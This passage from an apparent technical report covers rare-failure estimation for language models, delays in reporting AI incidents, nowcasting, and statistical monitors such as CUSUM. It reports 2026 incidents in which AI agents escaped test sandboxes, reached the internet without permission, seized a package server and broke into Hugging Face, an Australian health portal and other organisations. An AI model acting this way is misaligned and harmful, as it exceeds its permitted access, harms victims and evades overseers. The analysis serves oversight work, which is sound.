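Some methods leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so the method helps only if that activity shows some sign of a failure before the failure is complete.

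A related approach breaks a rare event into more common stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each of six successive thresholds passes it, one in a million passes them all. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used such stages on very small models to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no cases in this range and so returned an estimate of zero. The staged method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

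### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further, to make some failure rarer. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the change made by this training to measure how often the failure still happens. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the training. By the rule of three, both failure rates were below about 0.15%, but this doesn't show whether the training made failures rarer.

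The amplification step reverses the training and then goes further. For each possible next token u, let M(u) be its probability before fine-tuning and N(u) its probability after. The amplified model uses

log p(u) = log M(u) + α[log M(u) − log N(u)] − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Positive values push the model away from what it learned. If fine-tuning reduced the probability of an insecure choice from 1% to 0.1%, that choice has a probability of about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

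The next step is to find a value of α at which failures are common enough to count but the failure rate is not yet levelling off towards 100%. To avoid labelling outputs at every α, Reichherzer and colleagues measure how far the amplified model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. This distance usually stops growing once nearly all outputs are failures, so it roughly tracks the rise in the failure rate. They choose the last α in the range where the logarithm of this approximate rate rises in a nearly straight line, which was α = 4.5 in the token example.

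They then label 1,024 outputs at the chosen level. In one such batch, 124 were failures, a rate of 12.1%. To carry the rate back to the fine-tuned model, they need the slope of its logarithm. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its proportional change is the average of their proportional changes. The model's token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure would become more or less likely as α changes, and averaging these values over the 124 failures estimates the slope s. The estimated rate at another level β is

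P(β) = P(α) × e^((β − α)s)

With an invented slope of 1.5, the rate at β = −1 would be 0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3.2 in 100,000. A slope of 1.6 would give 1.8 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter because the calculation extrapolates so far.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task, and ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the count for 37 of them. One of the four misses involved a model that converts files from one data format to another. Direct sampling found 8 failures in 100,000 runs, while ALE estimated about 1 in 100,000. The ratio of the estimate to the count was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.26. Importance sampling did worse, with estimates 18 and 24 times too low.

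Only one of the eight programs that failed in the direct count also appeared among the amplified failures. All eight used the safe file loader the fine-tuning had taught, but didn't handle an error that the loader raised on a malicious file. Reversing the training probably made the model use the unsafe loader more often, which is a different failure. The eight programs failed the security test, but that doesn't show that an attack would have worked, so the direct count also depends on how one defines a failure.

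The intervals don't cover kinds of failure absent from the amplified batch. ALE's error bands also leave out any bend in the line between the amplified model and the target, and uncertainty about where to sample. The sampling point matters a good deal. When the researchers moved it one unit further from the original model, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count.

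ALE's estimate can also be accurate without good coverage. For the same file-conversion task one training step earlier, the estimate was 14% below the direct count of 5 in 50,000, although none of the programs in that count appeared in the amplified batch. An auditor could not have distinguished this case from the one where the estimate was far off, because checking the overlap requires the large direct count that ALE is meant to replace. The evidence so far comes from one small model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

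### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A failure rate measured on one prompt may not apply to another, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A model that receives many more prompts in use than in testing will probably receive some riskier than any its developers tried.

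Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst of those prompts will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, the share S of prompts that exceed a high score follows

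log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of n prompts should have a score near the point where S = 1/n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth riskiest has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a failure probability of 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

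The researchers tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less compute than sampling many answers, but it misses other harmful wordings. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

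The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test prompts already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and left uncertainty estimates to future work. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of a single harmful sentence, and predicted the worst cases well in a set of unseen prompts. Their test was easier because the new set was only about twice as large as the old one, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same requests in both.

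### Failures with an unknown trigger

Suppose the invented company's 10 missed violations all occur when a task mentions a particular supplier, and nobody knows this. The supplier appears in only 10 of the million runs each day, and the classifier rates none of them as suspicious.

Sampling by risk score would make these runs less likely to reach a reviewer, and any that did would have a very large weight. ALE and the method of Angell and colleagues estimate failure rates for prompts the developer provides, so they would miss the problem unless one of those prompts named the supplier. Even then, the altered model would have to produce this kind of failure more often, or ALE's line would have to give the right rate based on other failures.

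An extreme-value forecast assumes that the riskiest prompts in testing can be used to predict the riskiest in use. If the company tested 1,000 prompts from its real traffic, there would be a 99% chance that none mentioned the supplier. In that case, the ten highest scores would contain no information about the trigger, even if they fitted a line well.

A random sample of 10,000 unflagged runs would probably miss the violations too, but its upper bound of 300 would still be correct. The rule of three requires only that the sample is random and that reviewers would recognise a violation if they read one. The bound therefore holds whatever causes the failures and however suspicious they look, but it is 30 times the true number.

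## Reporting latency: from the event to the overseer

The estimates so far come from runs that someone at the company can read today. Regulators, victims and the public depend on what the company tells them and may hear about an incident months after it happened.

### Five stages of delay

Five things have to happen between an incident and a response. A person or program detects something unusual. Someone recognises what it is, and then reports it to the company's decision-makers. The company notifies outsiders, such as the victim or a regulator. Finally, someone acts, for example by closing a security hole. The total latency is the sum of these delays, so speeding up a stage that took a day saves at most a day.

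The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, after another 29 days.

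The delays continued after the email reached the agency's public inbox. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security hole on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18 and the notification to September 10. The gap is 83 days on either country's calendar, not 84, because June 18 is the American date of the breach and September 10 is the Australian date of the email.

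Most of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

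Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. On September 1, nine days before the email, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing Guardian Australia, reports criticism of OpenAI for not raising the breach at this meeting. The delay was in internal reporting if the security team's finding had not yet reached Altman, and in notification if it had.

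### Four incidents from 2026

The table compares this breach with three other cases in which AI agents broke into real systems during tests or training. The last column shows the time from the start of the incident to the day the public learned which company's AI was responsible. Some entries are ranges because Anthropic and Google gave only the month.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victims told | Public | Days to public |
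|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare (Australian dates) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 97 |
| Anthropic's Claude at three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 91–120 |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | Date not public | September 18 | 110–140 |

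OpenAI had its first warning 46 days before the break-in in the Hugging Face case, although this case looks like the fastest. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on May 26 and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

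The third signal came after the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the server that supplied them with software packages. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders were still unaware of the message board or its significance. The company had detected all three signals but failed to recognize their significance and report them properly internally. The agents soon found another way out and began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11.

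Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's systems started a new investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it had found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their records and recognised that they were looking at the same incident.

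The last stage took longer. OpenAI started containing the agents on July 20, stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack on July 25, and shut down a leftover version from the same model family on July 29.

In Anthropic's case, the evidence sat in stored transcripts until someone looked for it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

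In one of these incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry. PyPI's automatic security systems detected and removed it after about an hour, but the removal didn't reveal that an AI company's test had produced the package, or that Claude had used it to steal a security firm's credentials.

The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Claude and Gemini escaped. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google had decided that the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing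 environment and hacked three companies*). Google says it told the victims and federal authorities, but it hasn't said when. The 110 to 140 days may therefore greatly overstate how long the victims waited to be told.

These incidents also show why an overseer has to check which date a database uses. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach under June 18, the US date of the breach. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 but describes incidents from April to July. A chart by report date would put Anthropic's incidents in September and suggest a wave of new break-ins. Charting by event date puts them in the right months but undercounts the most recent months, because many of those incidents haven't come to light.

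### When the legal clock starts

Most reporting laws limit only how long a company can take to notify a regulator after it learns of an incident. The table covers the main rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Time limit | Clock starts when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns of its model's involvement | August 2025 |
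| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or the danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer knows of the incident | January 2027 |

The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. It allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 73 of the Act sets separate limits for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The general limit is 15 days, also counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

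A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not limit how long discovery takes. A 15-day limit that started on August 12 would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by August 27, 69 days after it happened. A 72-hour limit would have reduced this to 57 days. Anthropic notified the victims three days after it found the break-ins. That is fast by any of these standards, but the earliest break-in was about three months old. These comparisons are hypothetical because the laws require reports to a regulator, not to the victim, and may not cover these breaches.

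A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so a deadline that runs from the event can be impossible to meet. But a deadline that runs only from discovery gives companies little reason to search for incidents. A law could fix this by requiring them to review their logs within a fixed time.

It can also be unclear when a company has discovered something. OpenAI's responders knew on June 27 that agents were misusing a server, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. Under the code of practice, the reporting period would start on July 20. If a rule also covered serious warning signs, the period could have started in June.

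The code lets a company send a short first report while it is still investigating, which addresses Kwon's reason for waiting. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Kwon now says OpenAI will notify victims even before it fully understands what happened.

Regulators need good dates to tell whether companies report on time. American medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report after they learn of a death, serious injury or malfunction. But many of the reports about AI devices that Babic and colleagues analysed lack an event date, so nobody can calculate how long after the event they arrived. California requires each report to include the date of the incident, which gives the total latency. It doesn't list the date of discovery as required, so the state may have to ask for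 it to check whether a company met the 15-day limit.

### Why a median of 70 days is probably too low

Manifold Security's ledger gives a broader measure than four well-known cases. As of October 30, 2026, it listed 59 incidents, with a median time to disclosure of 70 days, according to IT Brew. Manifold sells AI security products, and its staff decide what counts as an incident. Even if they chose well, the ledger's design probably makes the median too low.

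The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. One that happened on September 1, 2026 could appear in the ledger only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Every September 2026 incident in the ledger therefore has a delay below 70 days, and any with longer delays are still missing. This is called right truncation. The data omit events that nobody has reported yet, so long delays are missing more often than short ones.

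The effect can be large. Suppose incidents occurred at a steady rate from July 2025 to September 2026, companies will eventually disclose all of them, and each undisclosed incident has the same chance of disclosure every day. If the true median delay were 100 days, a ledger compiled on October 30 would contain about three-quarters of the incidents, with a median delay of 70 days. Manifold's figure is therefore consistent with a true median of 100 days. If incidents became more frequent over the period, the bias would be larger, because more of them would be recent.

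Leaving out incidents that companies never disclose biases the median in the same direction. In a list of 59 delays, the median is the 30th shortest. If companies had permanently hidden another 20 incidents, the median for all 79 would be the 40th shortest delay.

The figure may still be too high as a forecast for new incidents. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted several companies to search their old records, where they found incidents that were already months old. If companies now monitor their agents more closely, they should find the next incidents sooner.

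### Nowcasting

Right truncation also distorts counts. If agents cause 20 incidents a month and companies take three months on average to disclose them, about 60 incidents are undisclosed at any time. Nowcasting estimates the present count from reports that are still coming in.

Suppose a regulator knows from experience that 30% of incidents are reported within one month, 50% within two and 70% within three. If 20 incidents occur every month, the three latest months will show 14, 10 and 6 incidents, from oldest to newest. On a chart this looks like a steep improvement, even though the actual number of incidents per month hasn't changed.

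To correct for the delay, the regulator divides each count by the share of incidents that should be known by now. If R incidents are known and the expected share is q, the estimate is

N = R / q

The typical error is roughly √R / q, because the number of reports also varies by chance.

| Age of the month's data | Expected share known | Incidents known | Estimated total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
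| 3 months | 70% | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 months | 50% | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 month | 30% | 6 | 20 | 8 |

The estimates are right in this example because it uses exactly the expected counts. In practice, the number of incidents known after one month would vary by about √6, or 2.4. Dividing by 0.3 makes the error in the estimate about 8. One extra report raises the estimate for the latest month by more than three incidents. With six reports, a 95% interval for the monthly rate runs from about 7 to 44. The correction removes the false decline, but the estimate for the latest month is still too uncertain to show whether incidents are becoming more or less common.

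The regulator has to use past reports to estimate what share of incidents is reported within a given time, and right truncation can bias these estimates too. If it looked at the delays of all known incidents, it would conclude that reporting is faster than it is, because recent incidents with long delays are still missing. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that customers haven't yet claimed for. They use the chain-ladder method, which compares the total claims received by one age with the total received by the next, using only months old enough to have both totals.

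For months at least two months old, the regulator calculates what fraction of the incidents known after two months were already known after one. In the example this is 6/10, or 60%. For months at least three months old, 10/14, or 71%, of the incidents known after three months were already known after two. In the oldest months, for which reports have stopped arriving, 14/20, or 70%, of all incidents were known after three months. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.60 × 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.30, the share of all incidents known after one month.

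This calculation treats the oldest months as complete and leaves out incidents that nobody will ever report. Nowcasting therefore estimates how many incidents will eventually appear in the record, which can be far fewer than the number that occurred.

Incident counts for months that seem complete can also rise later. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and has informed over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity, according to The Indian Express. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Suppose a similar search adds 10 incidents to each of the regulator's old months, raising each total from 20 to 30. Then only 6 of the 30 incidents, or 20%, were known after one month, and every earlier estimate was a third too low.

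The search also violates the error estimates' assumption that incidents are discovered independently. When reports arrive in batches, as they did after the Hugging Face disclosure, the true uncertainty is larger than √R / q.

### When reporting speeds up

Nowcasting assumes that new incidents come to light as quickly as old ones did, which may already be wrong for AI agents. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. According to KBC, Kwon said that by October the company was monitoring training in real time and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

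Suppose companies start to report 60% of incidents within a month instead of 30%, while the true number stays at 20 a month. The latest month now shows 12 incidents. A regulator who still assumes 30% would divide 12 by 0.3 and estimate 40, twice the true number. Faster reporting would look like a surge in incidents, perhaps just after a new law had taken effect. If companies became slower and reported only 15% within a month, the latest month would show 3 incidents and the estimate would fall to 10.

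The regulator can't avoid this by using only recent data to estimate the shares, because the data for the months since reporting habits changed are still incomplete.

If companies supplied the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, the regulator could see whether a new deadline had shortened the time from discovery to report. It could then update its estimate of that delay without changing its estimate of the time from event to discovery. The time to discovery could still change without the regulator noticing at first, for example if companies began monitoring their agents more closely.

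Without those dates, the regulator can wait for more reports. A count of 12 after one month could mean 40 incidents with the usual delays, or 20 with faster reporting. With the usual delays, the share of incidents known would rise from 30% to 50% in the second month, adding about 8 reports. With faster reporting, it would rise from 60% to 75%, adding about 3. Eight or more new reports would strongly suggest a real increase in incidents, and two or fewer would suggest faster reporting. But five would be about equally likely in either case, and the regulator would have to wait at least another month to find out.

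## Detecting a change: speed against false alarms

An overseer who receives every signal immediately still needs time to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the invented company runs an automated check on its agents once a day. While the agents are normal, the check fires on 10% of days by chance. If an update degrades them, it fires on 60% of days. If the company raises an alarm the first time the check fires, it will notice a degraded system after 1.7 days on average, but it will also have a false alarm about every 10 days while the agents are normal. To reduce false alarms, it has to wait for more evidence while the agents keep working.

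Weaker signals take longer to detect. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of the measurement's standard deviation at observation 500. With one threshold, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A lower threshold would react faster, but in the same data it gives a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations lasts two months at one observation a day, or one second at 60 a second.

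### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for adding up evidence of a change. It gives each observation x a score called the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = ln[P(x | degraded) / P(x | normal)]

A day when the daily check fires scores ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, and a day when it doesn't scores ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. The average score is 0.1 × 1.79 − 0.9 × 0.81 = −0.55 on a normal day and 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75 on a degraded one.

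A simple running total of these scores would react too slowly. After 100 normal days it would stand at about −55, and a degraded system would need about 73 days just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The reset has the same effect as adding up the evidence for a change from each possible past starting date and using the largest total.

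For example, suppose h is 5 and the check fires, stays silent, fires twice, stays silent and fires again. W goes from 0 to 1.79, 0.98, 2.77, 4.56, 3.75 and 5.55, so the alarm comes on the sixth day. Three firings in a row would also be enough, since they would raise W from 0 to 5.38.

With a CUSUM threshold of h, the mean time to a false alarm is at least eʰ. The detection delay is roughly h divided by the average score after the change, which is 0.75 here. The table compares two CUSUM thresholds with simpler rules.

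| Alarm rule | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay after a change |
|---|---|---|
| First firing | 10 days | 1.7 days |
| Three firings in a row | 1,110 days | 9 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | At least 148 days | About 7 days |
| CUSUM, h = 7 | At least 1,100 days | About 9 days |

Raising h from 5 to 7 adds less than three days to the delay but multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by more than seven. The actual mean time to a false alarm is longer than guaranteed, at about 740 days for h = 5 and several thousand for h = 7. CUSUM with h = 7 detects a change about as quickly as waiting for three firings in a row, with far fewer false alarms, because a single silent day does not cancel all the evidence before it.

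Requiring several flags in a row did not produce earlier alarms on language models either. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested monitors that score a model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flags allowed a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms, but the first alarm came no earlier because it had to wait for the full run of flags.

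### Lorden's bound

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice of an alarm rule as a problem of when to stop observing. He considered all rules whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ, and judged each by its worst average delay, whenever the change happens and whatever the observations showed beforehand. For large γ, the smallest possible delay is approximately

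ln γ / D

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change. Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It measures how much evidence each observation provides.

Lorden showed that CUSUM with h = ln γ satisfies the false-alarm limit (*Change, dependence, and discovery*, 2025). Its delay approaches the minimum as γ grows, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for this problem. According to Xie and colleagues, later researchers proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ.

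In the daily check, D is 0.75, so with γ at 148 the minimum detection delay is about ln(148)/0.75 = 6.7 days. A company that wants a much faster alarm without more false ones needs a better check or more frequent checks. If degraded agents set off the check on only 20% of days instead of 60%, D would fall to 0.044, and CUSUM with h = 5 would take roughly 100 days to detect the change.

The bound assumes that the change is sudden and lasting, that observations are independent, and that the overseer knows their distribution before and after the change. If the check fires on 20% of normal days rather than the assumed 10%, CUSUM with h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 86 days instead of every 740. This is well below the supposed minimum of 148 days.

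A few normal periods may not be enough to learn the normal distribution. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) trained a small language model three times without problems, set alarm thresholds from each pair of runs and tested them on the remaining run. Every test produced a false alarm, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The standard deviations measured variation within a run, and the healthy runs differed from one another by more than that.

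*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) analyses a robust version of CUSUM for an overseer who knows only a range for each distribution. This version calculates its scores from the two distributions, one from each range, that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose the company knows only that the check fires on at most 20% of normal days and at least 50% of degraded ones. It would score a firing as ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and a silence as ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. The guarantee of 148 days then holds for any normal rate up to 20%. However, if degraded agents set off the check on 60% of days, the alarm takes about two weeks instead of one.

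It is also doubtful that the observations are independent. If a network fault that makes the check fire lasts several days, the probability of three firings in a row is much higher than 0.1³. Lai extended the theory to dependent observations in 1998, but the overseer then needs to know how each observation depends on earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the dependent case is more relevant to language models, because the signals in a stream of interactions depend on what came before.

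### Repeated looks at the same test

Many overseers would use an ordinary statistical test to check whether the error rate has risen. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the overseer runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. But an overseer who reruns it every day risks another false alarm each time. With a standard two-sided test on accumulating data, testing ten times at even intervals raises the probability of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and testing a hundred times raises it to about 37%. If the overseer never stops testing, a false alarm is certain eventually.

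The overseer could divide the 5% false-alarm probability among all the looks, but this weakens the test because it treats each look as a separate risk, even though today's data are mostly the same as yesterday's. Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the overseer looks.

An overseer can build such a test by betting against the claim that the system is normal. In the daily check, the bet starts with $1, which is multiplied by 6 after each firing (0.6/0.1) and by 4/9 after each silence (0.4/0.9). If the system is normal, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An overseer who raises the alarm at $20 can therefore check the balance every day forever with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

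The logarithm of this balance is the running total without CUSUM's reset, so it has the same weakness. After 100 normal days almost nothing is left of the dollar, and if the system then degraded, the balance would take about 77 days to reach $20. CUSUM would react in about a week, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, applied anytime-valid tests to monitoring deployed models. They argue that overseers should ignore changes in a model's inputs that do not make it perform worse. Their method first uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. As new labels arrive, it calculates a lower bound on the error rate since deployment that is valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower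 bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the overseer has chosen.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it altered images. Moving the digits was the only alteration that consistently set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful one. A test for any change in the images would also have reacted to alterations that barely affected accuracy.

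The overseer doesn't need to know either distribution, and the error rate can drift, but the method requires independent observations and a limit on how bad a single error can be. When the error rate drifts, the method tests the average error rate since deployment, which dilutes a late deterioration. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time for 200 days and 30% of the time after that. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average passes 15% only 67 days after the change, and the statistical delay adds to that.

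Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe avoiding this dependence on the past by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a probability of at most δ of ever giving a false alarm, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. In the daily check, starting a new $1 bet every day and raising an alarm when any bet reaches $148 is the same as running CUSUM with h = 5.

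### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

These tests need true labels, which usually come from people. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number required by adding machine labels and correcting their average error with prediction-powered inference (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*). In their experiments, each time step had one case with a true label and 15 with only a machine label.

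The method guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This holds even if the machine labels are poor, though the alarm then takes longer. The guarantee requires that the losses lie within a fixed range, that the calibration data are independent draws from the normal period, and that each step includes at least one true label from a case drawn at random from that step's data. Zhang and colleagues usually set δ to 25%, which is loose for an alarm that might lead a company to retrain or replace its model. A stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

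Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, they introduced harder questions that another model had failed to answer. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the true labels. Of the 300 steps between the change and the alarm, about 80 came from averaging over the whole period and 220 from statistical uncertainty.

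Better machine labels shortened the delay more. One method learned from past data how much to rely on the machine labels. Its average alarm came at step 509 with labels from a small Qwen model and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. Even the best result came 250 steps after the harder questions began.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added more and more random noise to the images a program was classifying. The program's average error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with both kinds of label and about step 800 with true labels alone. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

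### Detecting the start of a hallucination

A change can also happen within a single answer, when a language model begins to hallucinate, meaning that it states things that are false or that its source doesn't support. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens appear between the start of a hallucination and an alarm. The test used 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the texts contained hallucinations. The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including the probability the model had assigned to it.

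Itkin set each detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. He estimated D at about 3.5, so Lorden's bound gives a minimum delay of (ln 100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower.

| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset |
|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens |
| Nonlinear score, accumulated with CUSUM | 13.4 tokens |
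| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens |

Most of the improvement, 12.9 tokens, came from the better score for individual tokens. Accumulating the scores saved another 4.5 tokens. The recurrent network's ability to carry information forward from earlier tokens saved 1.9, which could be due to chance.

These delays exclude hallucinations the detectors missed. The fastest detector caught only 24% of onsets, while the nonlinear score without accumulation caught 40%, so their average delays are based on different sets of cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the text, the mean delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes around the time the passage ends.

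The false-alarm limit was also generous. The texts are about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens averages more than one per text, even in texts with no hallucination. Limiting false alarms to 1% of those texts would require a per-token rate roughly 100 times lower. Lorden's bound would then only double, to 2.6 tokens, but real detectors would probably miss more hallucinations.

Itkin attributes part of the large gap between the detectors and the bound to evidence that the scores fail to capture. Itkin calculates that the recurrent network's score provides only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. The usual formula then gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the real one. Itkin attributes the rest to the short time in which detection happens. The formula describes long runs of observations, but the network typically raises its alarm within the 22 or so tokens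 over which its scores are correlated. The standard correction for correlation doesn't fit either, since it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens. Changing the training objective didn't help, and neither did measuring whether the model contradicted itself when it answered again. The bound is probably too low, since it treats tokens as independent. All these figures come from one collection of texts, so they may not apply to other models or subjects.

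### A calibrated threshold against sequential tests

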